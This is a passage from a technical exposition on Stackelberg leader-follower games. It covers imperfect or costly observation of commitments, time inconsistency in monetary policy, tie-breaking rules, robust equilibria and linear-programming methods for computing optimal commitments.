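The follower in Bagwell's argument ignores the signal because it already knows what the leader has done. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that nobody is that certain of another person's behaviour without observing it. A real follower has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so the signal is informative. If the follower uses the signal, the leader has a reason to influence it.

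Suppose the follower thinks that 2% of leaders always play Up, 2% always play Down, and the rest choose the action with the higher expected payoff. With a 1% error rate, either signal is then more likely to be true than false, whatever the ordinary leaders do, so the follower always acts on it. An ordinary leader's expected payoff is 1.98 from Down and 1.02 from Up, so it plays Down, and the game has no other equilibrium.

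With a noisy signal, the follower's doubt about the leader has to be larger than the signal's error rate to rule out Bagwell's equilibrium, although Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer write as if the slightest doubt were enough. If only one leader in a thousand were unusual, the follower could still be confident enough to disregard a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred, and that equilibrium would survive.

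The kind of flaw in the follower's observation matters as well as its size. Suppose the follower sees the leader's action perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and knows which has happened. A follower who sees the action can't attribute it to an observation error. If the follower expects Down when it sees nothing, the leader earns 2 from Down and p + 3(1 − p) from Up, so Down is better whenever p is above one half. The leader then gets the full Stackelberg payoff in the only equilibrium. In this game, a commitment that goes unseen 40% of the time is safer than one that the follower sees with a 1% error. The thresholds vary by game. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the leader keeps its full advantage when p is at least three quarters and has none when p is below two thirds.

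### Testing the argument with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They used the two-by-two game with the payoffs rescaled into German marks. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope, and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal written on the outside would be true. The follower chose before opening the envelope. For each level of accuracy, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, never meeting the same person twice. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session with 22 more students.

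| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders playing Down in the first round | Leaders playing Down in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Beginners facing obvious noise behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted, but experience moved them the other way. The followers' behaviour explains why. In the pure equilibrium they should play Left whatever the signal, yet after a Down signal they did so in only 16 of 212 cases. They took the signal at face value, and the leaders learned to rely on this. (The odd result at 100% accuracy is probably boredom. Huck and Müller thought that students who understood the game after two rounds began to vary their choices for the sake of it.)

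Play in the final rounds fit the mixed equilibrium but didn't confirm it, because Up signals were so rare by then that Huck and Müller could hardly test whether followers mixed in the predicted proportions. They also expected that play might settle between the simultaneous and Stackelberg outcomes if players had more than two actions.

### When looking costs something

A follower may be able to see the commitment perfectly, but only by spending money or effort, such as by hiring an inspector or reading a long contract. Várdy (2004) found that any positive observation cost, however small, eliminates the leader's advantage in pure strategies. Much as with noise, this happens because a follower who is sure of the leader's action won't spend anything to see it.

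In the two-by-two game, a mixed equilibrium again gives the leader the full Stackelberg payoff of 2. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. The leader plays Down 99% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and plays Right without looking the other half. The follower expects 0.99 whether or not it looks. The leader is also indifferent, because Down gives it 2 and Up gives it 1 or 3 with equal probability, which averages 2.

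This rescue fails in many games with continuous choices. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) proves this for contests, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize. The quantity duopoly illustrates the proof. Whatever firm 2 believes, it has a single best output if it doesn't look. If it looks with some probability, firm 1's expected profit is a weighted average of two curves, one for when firm 2 looks and one for when it doesn't. Both curves bend downward everywhere, so their average does too. The average therefore has a single peak, which gives firm 1 one best output and no reason to mix. Firm 2 can work out that output without paying to look, so it never looks, and firm 1 is back in the simultaneous game with an output of 4 and a profit of 16. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends the result to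 standard quantity and price duopolies, and also finds that the advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational.

When the follower must spend time or money to look, the leader benefits if what the follower sees is partly random. Morgan and Várdy contrast a lobbying group, whose spending a rival can discover, with a long jumper, whose distance the next jumper can see. Distance depends on luck as well as effort, so even a rival who knows exactly how hard the first jumper tried learns something by looking. If looking takes little enough time or money, the rival looks, and the first jumper keeps the whole value of moving first.

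In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Morgan and Várdy found that leaders kept their advantage when followers could observe the leader's move at a small cost, but lost it when the cost was large. A small cost is therefore probably less dangerous to the leader than it is in theory, though a modeler who relies on this is assuming that followers will pay to look when strictly rational players wouldn't.

### Seeing only some of the draws

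Mixed commitments are also harder to observe, because the follower usually has to estimate the leader's probabilities by watching for a while and counting its moves. In the two-by-two game, the best mixed commitment gives the leader a payoff of 2.5, but only if the follower knows that the probability of Up is one half.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied a follower who sees a limited number of independent draws from the leader's mixed strategy, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and best-responds to them. In the two-by-two game, that follower plays Left if more than half of the draws were Up, and Right otherwise. If the true probability of Up is p, the leader gets 2 + p from Right and only p from Left, so its average payoff is

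2 + p − 2 × (the probability that most of the draws are Up).

At p = 0.5 and with an odd number of draws, that probability is one half, and the leader earns 1.5. More draws don't help, because the follower's estimate gets closer to one half but still falls on the wrong side half the time. The commitment that is ideal under perfect observation therefore does worse than playing Down, which earns 2.

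| Probability of Up | 25 draws | 101 draws | 1,001 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 2.27 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.40 | 2.09 | 2.36 | 2.40 |
| 0.45 | 1.84 | 2.14 | 2.45 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The leader can fix this by choosing a mix further from the point where the follower would switch its response. If the follower has seen 25 draws, the leader should play Up about 30% of the time. The leader can move closer to the switching point as the follower sees more draws.

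Muthukumar and Sahai proved that this pattern is general. If the leader has two actions, its ideal commitment is mixed, and its payoff drops sharply just past that commitment, then the loss from using the ideal commitment never disappears, however many draws the follower sees. The leader can approach the ideal payoff by moving its commitment slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired response. The shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. The most the leader could gain above the ideal payoff by exploiting the follower's confusion shrinks at a similar rate. In simulated security games with five targets and random payoffs, the ideal commitment did badly on average, so the problem isn't confined to specially chosen examples.

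A follower who sees only a few draws from a mixed commitment can misjudge it. This problem does not arise with a pure commitment, where every draw is the same. In zero-sum games, limited observation can only help the leader, who gains whatever the follower loses by making mistakes. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's zero-sum examples, a leader whose follower has seen a single draw earns 3/4 instead of 1/2.

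### Why a leader may want to go back on its word

A follower who sees the commitment perfectly will still ignore it if the leader is likely to break it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that government policy often has this problem, now called time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the outset stops being best once other people have acted on it. For example, a government that promises low taxes on new factories has a reason to raise them once the factories are built. This can happen without bad intentions, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that the problem appears even in a society of identical households.

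Inflation is the standard example, in a form close to that of Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. The central bank leads by announcing an inflation rate. The public follows by forming an expectation and writing it into wage contracts, and it wants that expectation to be right. Then the bank sets actual inflation. Higher inflation than expected makes labour cheap and raises employment, which the bank likes, but inflation itself is costly. The bank's payoff is

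2 × (inflation − expected inflation) − inflation²/2.

If the bank must keep to its announcement, the public expects the inflation it announces. The surprise is then zero, so inflation only lowers the bank's payoff. The best announcement is zero inflation, which gives a payoff of 0.

If the bank is not bound, it takes expectations as fixed when it acts. The derivative of its payoff is 2 minus inflation, so it chooses inflation of 2 whatever the public expects. The public foresees this and expects 2. Because inflation matches expectations, employment does not rise, and the bank's payoff is −2.

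| | Bank delivers 0 | Bank delivers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public expects 0** | 0 | 2 |
| **Public expects 2** | −4 | −2 |

Delivering inflation of 2 gives the bank a payoff 2 higher than delivering 0 in each row, just as Up beats Down by 1 in each column of the two-by-two game. The bank would be better off if it couldn't surprise anyone. It also can't earn trust by keeping its word once, since zero inflation when the public expects 2 gives it the worst payoff in the table.

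The argument changed the debate about whether central banks should follow fixed rules. The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that discretion had previously seemed to dominate fixed rules, because a bank with discretion could always do what a good rule would require. In this example, a bank with discretion could announce zero inflation, but nobody would believe it.

### What holds a commitment in place

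Commitment is usually a matter of degree. *A Continuum of Commitment* (Weber, 2014) models it as the leader's cost of revising an announced action, a cost the leader can choose in advance. In the two-by-two game, any cost above 1 holds the leader to Down.

The requirement is stricter in the duopoly. The cost of revising must exceed the most that firm 1 could gain after any response firm 2 might choose, which is 9. A cost of 3 is enough if firm 1 has announced an output of 6 and firm 2 responds with 3, because firm 1 would gain only 2.25 by revising to 4.5. But firm 2 could instead produce 6 and drive the price to zero. Firm 1 would then gain 9 by cutting its output to 3, so it would pay the 3 to revise, and firm 2 would earn the leader's profit of 18.

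Law can impose such a penalty. In the inflation example, a penalty of more than 2 for any positive inflation makes zero inflation the bank's best choice, whatever the public expects. The penalty works only if the bank, or the government behind it, can't repeal it when tempted to inflate, so a rule that takes years to amend is better than one that a minister can suspend overnight.

Delegation changes who makes the later decision. If a government hands monetary policy to a banker who doesn't care about surprise gains in employment, the banker's payoff is −inflation²/2, so the banker chooses zero inflation. For this to work as a commitment, the public must be able to see the appointment, and the government must be unable to overrule the banker.

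Sunk costs can make a commitment hold without anyone having to enforce it, because they change the leader's later incentives. Suppose the price in the duopoly is 15 − x − y and each unit needs equipment costing 3, so that profits are the same as before. Firm 1 buys equipment for 6 units in advance and can't resell it. When both firms later choose their outputs at the same time, firm 1 has already spent the 3 per unit and can't recover it by producing less. If firm 2 produces 3, firm 1 maximizes (12 − x)x by producing 6. The pair (6, 3) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which it was not before. If firm 1 could sell the equipment back at full price, it would cut its output to 4.5 and the commitment would fail.

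Reputation works when the leader expects to need trust again. Suppose that a bank which breaks its promise faces one year in which the public expects 2, after which trust returns, and that a payoff next year counts for δ times as much as one this year. Breaking a target of t gains (2 − t)²/2 now and costs δ(4 − t²)/2 next year. The lowest target the bank will keep is therefore

t = 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

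With δ at 0.9 that is about 0.1, and with δ at 0.5 it is about 0.67. Barro and Gordon likewise found that reputation gives an average of the ideal and discretionary outcomes, closer to discretion when the policymaker discounts the future heavily. Under a harsher punishment, in which the public never trusted the bank again, a δ of 0.5 would be enough to sustain zero inflation.

Reputation can hold a leader to a commitment only if people can detect breaches, which is hard when the commitment is to a mixed strategy. A transport authority that promises to inspect 10% of trains could quietly cut the rate to 8%. A passenger who made 100 trips would then meet about 8 inspections instead of 10, but chance alone typically shifts the count by about 3. An authority that wants credit for its inspection rate would do better to publish auditable records than to rely on passengers' experience.

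### How to tell that the assumption fails

Once the model is solved, the modeler can check the commitment by holding the follower's predicted response fixed and finding the leader's best response to it. If that is the committed action, the solution is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the leader needs no outside constraint to keep to it. Otherwise, the difference in payoff is what the leader would gain by switching, and the modeler should be able to name the law, contract, sunk cost or future loss that outweighs this gain. If nobody can name one, the leader probably isn't committed.

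The follower's past behaviour is evidence too. If the leader has changed its action several times and the follower's choices haven't changed, the follower either doesn't see the changes or doesn't expect them to last. If the bank announced zero inflation a year ago and wage contracts still allow for 2%, that suggests disbelief, since the announcement was public. It also helps to know whether the follower had seen the action itself, a report of it, a sample of past actions, or only their results when it chose.

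When a commitment fails one of these checks completely, the simultaneous game is the natural replacement. A commitment that fails only partly needs a more careful model. For example, an attacker might see uniformed patrols but not plain-clothes ones. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) develops a way to model a defender when only some aspects of its actions are observable. Other leaders can commit only to a range. For example, a firm might be able to promise to produce at least 5 units but not exactly 6.

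*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) shows that a leader with limited commitment earns something between the simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs if the available commitments divide the leader's choices into intervals that don't overlap. With other sets of available commitments, the leader can earn less than its worst payoff in the simultaneous game.

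## Deciding how the follower breaks ties

A Stackelberg model can fail to predict the outcome even when the leader is committed to a strategy and the follower observes it. In the two-by-two game, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right if the leader plays Up and Down with equal probability. The leader then gets 2.5 if the follower chooses Right and 0.5 if it chooses Left, but the model so far doesn't determine which the follower will choose.

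The leader's own optimization leads to this tie. The leader gains by playing Up more often until the follower is about to switch, so its best commitment is at the point where the follower is indifferent between the columns. The quantity duopoly avoided ties only because firm 2 had a single best output for each output of firm 1.

### Strong and weak equilibrium

Let BR(x) be the set of the follower's best responses to a commitment x, and let u(x, y) be the leader's payoff when the follower answers with y. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks the best response that suits the leader most, so the leader solves

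max over x of (max over y in BR(x) of u(x, y)).

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks the best response that suits the leader least, and the leader solves

max over x of (min over y in BR(x) of u(x, y)).

Optimization papers call these the optimistic and pessimistic versions. The follower gives up nothing in either of them, since it always chooses from BR(x). The versions differ only where the follower has a tie, as the leader's payoff in the two-by-two game shows:

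| Probability of Up | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.5 | 2 + p | 2 + p |
| p = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| p above 0.5 | p | p |

The strong version has a solution at p = 0.5, but the weak version has none. In the weak version, the leader can always improve on a value of p below 0.5 by raising it slightly, but its payoff drops to 0.5 when p reaches 0.5.

Salas gives an example with continuous choices. The leader picks a number x to minimize its cost, |x| + y. The follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy, so it picks 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and every y is equally good for it when x is zero. In the strong version, the leader picks x = 0, the follower helps by picking y = 0, and the leader's cost is zero. In the weak version, the follower would pick y = 1 at x = 0, making the leader's cost 1, so a slightly negative x is better. The cost is 0.1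 at x = −0.1 and 0.01 at x = −0.01, but no x brings it to zero.

A weak solution can exist if some commitment away from the tie does at least as well as the limit. Stein and Zemkoho (2026) give an example in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*. The leader minimizes x + y and the follower minimizes xy, again with y between 0 and 1. A positive x leads to y = 0, so the leader's objective equals x, while a negative x leads to y = 1, so it equals x + 1. If x must lie between −0.5 and 1, the leader can bring the objective close to zero with small positive values of x but can't reach zero. If x can go down to −2, the leader picks −2, which brings the objective to −1, and the problem has a solution.

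### Stepping back from the tie

Game theorists mostly use the strong version, even for security games, where the follower is an attacker with no wish to help. They usually argue that a leader who can remove the tie doesn't need the follower's help. A leader who plays Up 49% of the time makes Right strictly better for the follower, by 0.51 to 0.49, and gets 2.49 without assuming anything about ties.

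Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the strong and weak versions give the leader the same value in generic games, if the weak value is allowed to be a limit that the leader can approach but not necessarily reach. Generic games have no exact coincidences among their payoffs that a tiny change would destroy.

In a generic game, any action that is ever a best response is the only best response to some commitment. Suppose the leader wants the follower to play Right, but Right only ties for best response to the leader's chosen commitment. The leader can instead commit to a mixture that puts 99% of the weight on that commitment and 1% on another that makes Right strictly best. Right is then the follower's only best response, and the leader loses at most 1% of the range of its payoffs.

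The argument fails if the action the leader wants can tie but never win. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, construct games in which this happens. The following game has the same form, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here too, the leader's best commitment is an equal mixture of Up and Down, which earns 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie by going Right. Now suppose the follower cares only about getting a payoff of at least 1. Left guarantees this, but Right does so only when the leader plays Down. If the leader always plays Down, Right ties with Left, and otherwise Left is better. The leader gets 2 in the strong version and 1 in the weak version, and can't close the gap with a small adjustment. Bulinski and colleagues used such games to disprove a conjecture that a leader with a helpful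 follower never does worse when the follower settles for "good enough".

Randomly drawn payoffs would almost never produce a tie of this kind, but modelers often enter zeros and ones, or give equal payoffs to outcomes they see no reason to distinguish. Constraints can also prevent the leader from making the small adjustment. Bulinski and colleagues note that this can happen to a defender in a security game when there are limits on how it can allocate its resources.

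### Pure or unstable

A strong equilibrium can be fragile even when the leader could safely get almost the same payoff. Bulinski and colleagues call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader strictly less. The gap is the most the leader can lose this way, and it is 2 in the two-by-two game. They proved that if the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

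The proof starts by dividing the leader's commitments into regions according to the follower's best response. In the two-by-two game, Right is a best response when the probability of Up is between 0 and 0.5, and Left is a best response when that probability is between 0.5 and 1. Within a region the follower's response stays the same, so the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate and is highest at a corner. Each corner is either a pure strategy or a mixture on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between at least two responses.

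A mixed optimum is therefore stable only if the leader is also indifferent between the tied responses. In the two-by-two game, the leader's payoffs in the Left and Right columns would need to have the same total. The totals are 1 and 5, and the gap is half their difference, or 2. With random payoffs, the totals are equal with probability zero. A tie under a pure commitment also has probability zero, because it would require two of the follower's payoffs to be equal.

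Zero-sum games are an exception, because when the follower is indifferent between responses, the leader is too. In matching pennies, for example, committing to equal chances of heads and tails is a mixed strategy that is stable.

Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem concerns how much the leader can get, and Bulinski and colleagues' theorem concerns the one commitment that would earn exactly that amount. Both theorems hold in the two-by-two game. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.499, she gets 2.499 against any best-responding follower. If she raises that probability to 0.5, she gets either 2.5 or 0.5, depending on how the follower breaks the tie.

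Unstable optima are also common. If the follower's payoffs are those of the two-by-two game and the leader's four payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly from some range, the optimum is mixed about 40% of the time.

Bulinski and colleagues also bounded the chance that the gap is small. If the leader's payoffs are independent and uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and has a gap of at most g is no more than a constant times g/W, where the constant depends only on the number of actions. For the follower in the two-by-two game, their argument gives a bound of 2g/W. With payoffs between −10 and 10, the chance of a mixed optimum with a gap of 0.1 or less is therefore at most 2%. That is a share of all games, including any with a pure optimum, so it doesn't show that large gaps are the norm. Among the mixed optima in this example, though, at most about one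 in twenty has a gap that small.

### Leaving a safety margin

Moving slightly away from the tie is enough only if the follower best-responds exactly. If the leader plays Down 51% of the time, going Left lowers the follower's payoff by only 0.02 but lowers the leader's by 2. A follower who is slightly careless, or whose payoffs differ a little from the leader's estimates, could easily go Left.

Suppose the follower may forgo up to d. When the leader plays Down with probability q, the follower gets q from Right and 1 − q from Left, so going Left costs it 2q − 1. The leader needs this cost to be more than d, which means that

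q > (1 + d)/2.

The leader's payoff is 3 − q, or just under 2.5 − d/2. With d = 0.1, the leader has to play Down more than 55% of the time and earns just under 2.45. It gives up about 0.05 to avoid a possible loss of 2. The previous section describes a similar remedy for a follower who sees only a sample of the leader's actions.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general solution concept in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*. The leader maximizes its worst payoff over all responses with which the follower loses less than d compared with its best response. Because the loss must be strictly less than d, the leader can play Down exactly 55% of the time and earn 2.45. If the follower might also accept a loss of exactly d, the leader would have to play Down more than 55% of the time, and there would again be no best commitment. Gan and colleagues proved that, with the strict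 definition, an equilibrium exists in every finite game for every positive d.

How much a margin reduces the leader's payoff depends on how firmly the leader can steer the follower. Gan and colleagues measure this by the inducibility gap, the largest margin by which the leader can make any given follower action better than all the others. The gap is 1 in the two-by-two game, since always playing Down makes Right better by 1 and always playing Up makes Left better by 1. They proved that if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and d is smaller than the gap, the leader's payoff in the robust equilibrium is lower than in the strong one by at most d divided by the gap.

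The proof also gives a commitment that achieves this, in which the leader mixes its strong commitment with one that makes the desired response win by the full inducibility gap. For d = 0.1 in the two-by-two game, the leader puts 90% of the weight on the equal mixture and 10% on Down, so it plays Down 55% of the time. It loses 0.05 on its scale of 0 to 3, while the general bound allows a loss of up to 0.3.

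When d exceeds the inducibility gap, the leader's payoff can fall abruptly. In the two-by-two game, the leader can still guarantee a payoff of 2 at d = 1 by always playing Down. If the follower might forgo more than 1, no leader strategy ensures that it plays Right, and the leader can guarantee at most 1, by always playing Up.

Robust equilibria are also harder to compute than strong ones. Gan and colleagues found that even approximating them closely is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The running time of their exact algorithm roughly doubles with each additional follower action, so it is practical only when the follower has few actions. In larger games, the mixture from their proof is a reasonable substitute.

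### Solving the weak version with continuous decisions

In a bilevel program, the follower may be indifferent over a whole range of choices, and the strong and weak versions can then lead the leader to opposite decisions. In one of Stein and Zemkoho's examples, the leader chooses x from −1 to 1 and wants y to be as small as possible. The follower may choose any y between −x² and x² and is indifferent among them. In the strong version, the leader expects help, so picks x = 1 or −1 and hopes for y = −1. In the weak version, the leader fears the worst and picks x = 0, which forces y = 0.

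Weak bilevel programs are considered difficult because they have three levels. The follower minimizes its own cost, an imagined adversary then picks, from the follower's optimal choices, the one that is worst for the leader, and the leader minimizes the resulting cost. The strong version merges the last two steps because the leader and a helpful follower both want the leader's cost to be low.

Stein and Zemkoho found a way to merge the levels in the weak version too. They replace the adversary's maximization with its dual, a minimization that has the same optimal value and whose variables act as prices on the constraints. For their example with costs x + y and xy, this turns the whole weak problem into

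minimize x + u + wxz, subject to u + wx ≥ 1, with u and w non-negative and z between 0 and 1,

where x must also stay within the leader's limits. Here u is the price on the limit y ≤ 1, and w is the price on the requirement that y be optimal for the follower. The variable z is a trial choice for the follower, and minimizing over it finds the follower's lowest cost. Every level is now a minimization, so a solver can handle them all at once.

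The method requires that, for each x, the leader's cost be concave in y and the follower's problem be convex. It also requires a technical condition on the constraints. If everything is linear, the result is a nonconvex quadratic program with linear constraints, so a solver can stop at a point that is only locally optimal.

If the weak problem has no solution, the reformulation has none either. If x must lie between −0.5 and 1 in the example, the solver can lower the cost toward zero only by moving x toward zero from above, and w must then grow without limit to keep u + wx at least 1. A modeler who sees a variable grow this way should suspect that the weak problem has no solution.

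Stein and Zemkoho also proved that the usual second-order test for a strict local optimum fails at every point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations and inequalities for an optimum. Solvers that rely on second derivatives may therefore perform poorly, and Stein and Zemkoho recommend first-order methods, which use only first derivatives.

Stein and Zemkoho tested the reformulation on six small problems with known solutions. The general form solved all six in an average of 1.1 seconds, and a simplified form for linear problems solved all six in an average of 0.5 seconds. Of two older reformulations, one solved four problems in an average of 1.1 seconds and the other solved three in an average of 7.8 seconds. Stein and Zemkoho conclude that weak problems need not be harder than strong ones. Six small problems are limited evidence for that, especially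 as the tests used a heuristic search that can't certify a global optimum, and nonconvex quadratic programs can become very hard to solve as they grow.

### Choosing a tie-breaking rule

A modeler can first solve the strong version, then list all the follower's best responses at the solution and calculate the leader's payoff from each. If there is only one best response, or all of them give the leader the same payoff, the tie-breaking rule makes no difference.

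If the payoffs differ, the modeler should check whether the leader can break the tie by shifting its commitment slightly or promising the follower a small payment. In the two-by-two game, a payment of 0.01 for going Right lets the leader keep the equal mixture and earn 2.49. If the leader can break the tie, the strong value is a fair forecast of its payoff, and it is usually the easiest to compute. The leader should still carry out the adjusted plan rather than the strong solution, which leaves the follower indifferent and so gives it no reason to cooperate.

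When the leader can't break the tie, the strong version is appropriate only if the follower has some reason to help, as a subsidiary might. The weak version gives the leader a guarantee, which matters if the follower is hostile or a bad outcome would be very harmful. Some models take a weighted average of the two, but the leader may still have no optimal strategy, as in the weak version. If the follower in the two-by-two game broke ties in the leader's favour 90% of the time, the equal mixture would earn 2.3, and the leader would still earn more with a mixture just short of it. With several followers, the modeler must also decide which equilibrium the followers will reach, and results collected in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) suggest that the pessimistic choice may be much harder to compute.

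A robust equilibrium makes more sense when the follower's payoffs are estimates, because a tie in the estimates may not be a tie in the true payoffs. If each estimate could be off by 0.05, the follower's true best response could look up to 0.1 worse than another action, so the margin d should be at least 0.1. This protects the leader against estimation errors up to a known size. If the follower instead sometimes errs at random, the leader needs a model of how likely each error is.

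## Solving games with finitely many actions

Once the modeler has settled who leads, what the leader can commit to and how the follower breaks ties, they can compute the leader's best commitment. Pure commitments are the easiest case. The modeler finds the follower's best response to each of the leader's actions, then picks the action that gives the leader the highest payoff. In the two-by-two game, that action is Down.

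This doesn't work for mixed commitments, because there are infinitely many of them. The standard tool is linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Ordinary software solves linear programs with many thousands of variables.

### One linear program for a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, the leader wants the mixed strategy whose lowest average payoff, across all the follower's actions, is as high as possible. Let p(a) be the probability of the leader's action a, and let u(a, b) be the leader's payoff when the follower plays b. "The lowest of several payoffs" is not a linear expression, but an extra variable v gets round this. The maximin program is to

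maximize v, subject to v ≤ Σₐ p(a) u(a, b) for every follower action b,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Each inequality keeps v at or below the leader's payoff against one follower action. Since the program maximizes v, v ends up equal to the lowest of those payoffs.

Suppose Even leads in a version of matching pennies where Even wins 2 if both players choose heads, wins 1 if both choose tails, and loses 1 if they mismatch. If Even plays heads with probability p, the two inequalities are v ≤ 3p − 1 if Odd plays heads and v ≤ 1 − 2p if Odd plays tails. The largest v that satisfies both is 0.2, at p = 0.4, where the two lines cross. Even should therefore play heads less than half the time, although matching on heads pays more.

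The program leaves out the follower's payoffs because, for a zero-sum follower, hurting the leader and helping itself are the same thing. They are different in the two-by-two game, where the leader's maximin strategy is always to play Up, which guarantees a payoff of 1, although a mixed commitment can earn 2.5.

A method simpler than linear programming probably can't solve these games in general. George Dantzig showed in 1951 that solving zero-sum games and solving linear programs are computationally equivalent, though a later proof had to fill a gap in his argument. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala point out in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that optimal commitment includes zero-sum games as a special case, so linear programming is the best one can hope for.

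### One linear program per follower action

For nonzero-sum games, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard method in 2006. It guesses the follower's response and then checks every guess. For each follower action b*, a linear program finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make b* a best response:

maximize Σₐ p(a) u(a, b*), subject to Σₐ p(a) f(a, b*) ≥ Σₐ p(a) f(a, b) for every other follower action b,

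where f is the follower's payoff and the p(a) are again probabilities. Inside each program the follower's response is fixed, so the leader's payoff is linear and the best-response loop is gone. The modeler solves all the programs and keeps the best result.

In the two-by-two game, let p be the probability of Up. There are two programs:

| Response to induce | Maximize | Subject to | Solution | Leader's payoff |
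|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | p | p ≥ 1 − p | p = 1 | 1 |
| Right | 2 + p | 1 − p ≥ p | p = 0.5 | 2.5 |

The leader should therefore induce the follower to play Right. The "≥" in the constraint breaks the tie at p = 0.5 in the leader's favour, so the method computes the strong equilibrium.

Letchford and Conitzer's paper with Munagala has a slightly larger example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

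| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The leader wants to reach Middle-Left, but a follower who expects Middle plays Centre. To induce Left, the leader has to play Up at least as often as Middle. The best such strategy plays each half the time and earns 2. Inducing Centre earns at most 2/3, from playing each action a third of the time, and inducing Right earns 1, from always playing Down, so the leader chooses to induce Left. The leader gets nothing from Up-Left, so Up is useful here only because it attracts the follower to Left.

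Some of the programs may have no solution. For example, no commitment can induce a follower action that is always worse than another. At least one program has a solution, though, because every commitment has a best response.

### Why this is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Polynomial-time methods for linear programs have existed since 1979. A game with n follower actions requires solving n linear programs, so the whole procedure also takes polynomial time.

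Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players. The best-known algorithm, by Lemke and Howson, takes exponential time on some families of games. The problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a class of problems that have no known fast methods. Finding the Nash equilibrium that is best for a given player is NP-hard.

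The difference comes from how many cases one has to try. In a Nash equilibrium both players may need to mix, and each mixture has to keep the other player willing to mix. Given the set of actions each player uses with positive probability, a linear program can find the probabilities, but with 20 actions each there are about a trillion pairs of such sets. In the Stackelberg game the leader's strategy doesn't have to be a best response, and the follower already knows the leader's probabilities and has no need to mix, so there are only 20 responses to try.

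### Followers of several private types

The method is harder to apply when the leader doesn't know which kind of follower it faces. In a Bayesian game, the follower has a private type that determines its payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is.

Suppose the follower in the two-by-two game is equally likely to be of two types. Type A has the usual payoffs. Type B gets 4 from Up-Left, 1 from Down-Right and 0 otherwise, so it is much keener on Left and plays Right only if p is at most 0.2. The leader must choose one p for both. A single guess about the follower's response is no longer enough, because the types may respond differently, so the modeler needs a program for each combination of responses:

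| Type A plays | Type B plays | Allowed p | Leader's average payoff | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 to 0.2 | 2 + p | 2.2 |
| Right | Left | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 + p | 1.5 |
| Left | Left | 0.5 to 1 | p | 1 |
| Left | Right | None | | |

The leader plays Up 20% of the time and gets 2.2. The leader's best strategy depends on each type's probability as well as its payoffs. If type B were less than 15% likely, the leader would do better to ignore type B, play Up half the time, and accept that the follower will sometimes play Left.

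With two actions, there are four programs for two types and more than a million for 20 types. In this game nearly all of the million would be infeasible, because the leader's strategy is a single number and 20 thresholds cut a line into at most 21 pieces. This limit does not apply when the leader has many actions.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the Bayesian problem is NP-hard. Letchford and colleagues showed that it is also hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a share of the best payoff much larger than one divided by the number of types, even if the follower has only two actions. Their proof turns a network into a game in which every point is a type, and the leader can't get two linked types to both do what it wants. The leader must then find the largest set of points with no links between them, which is known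 to be hard.

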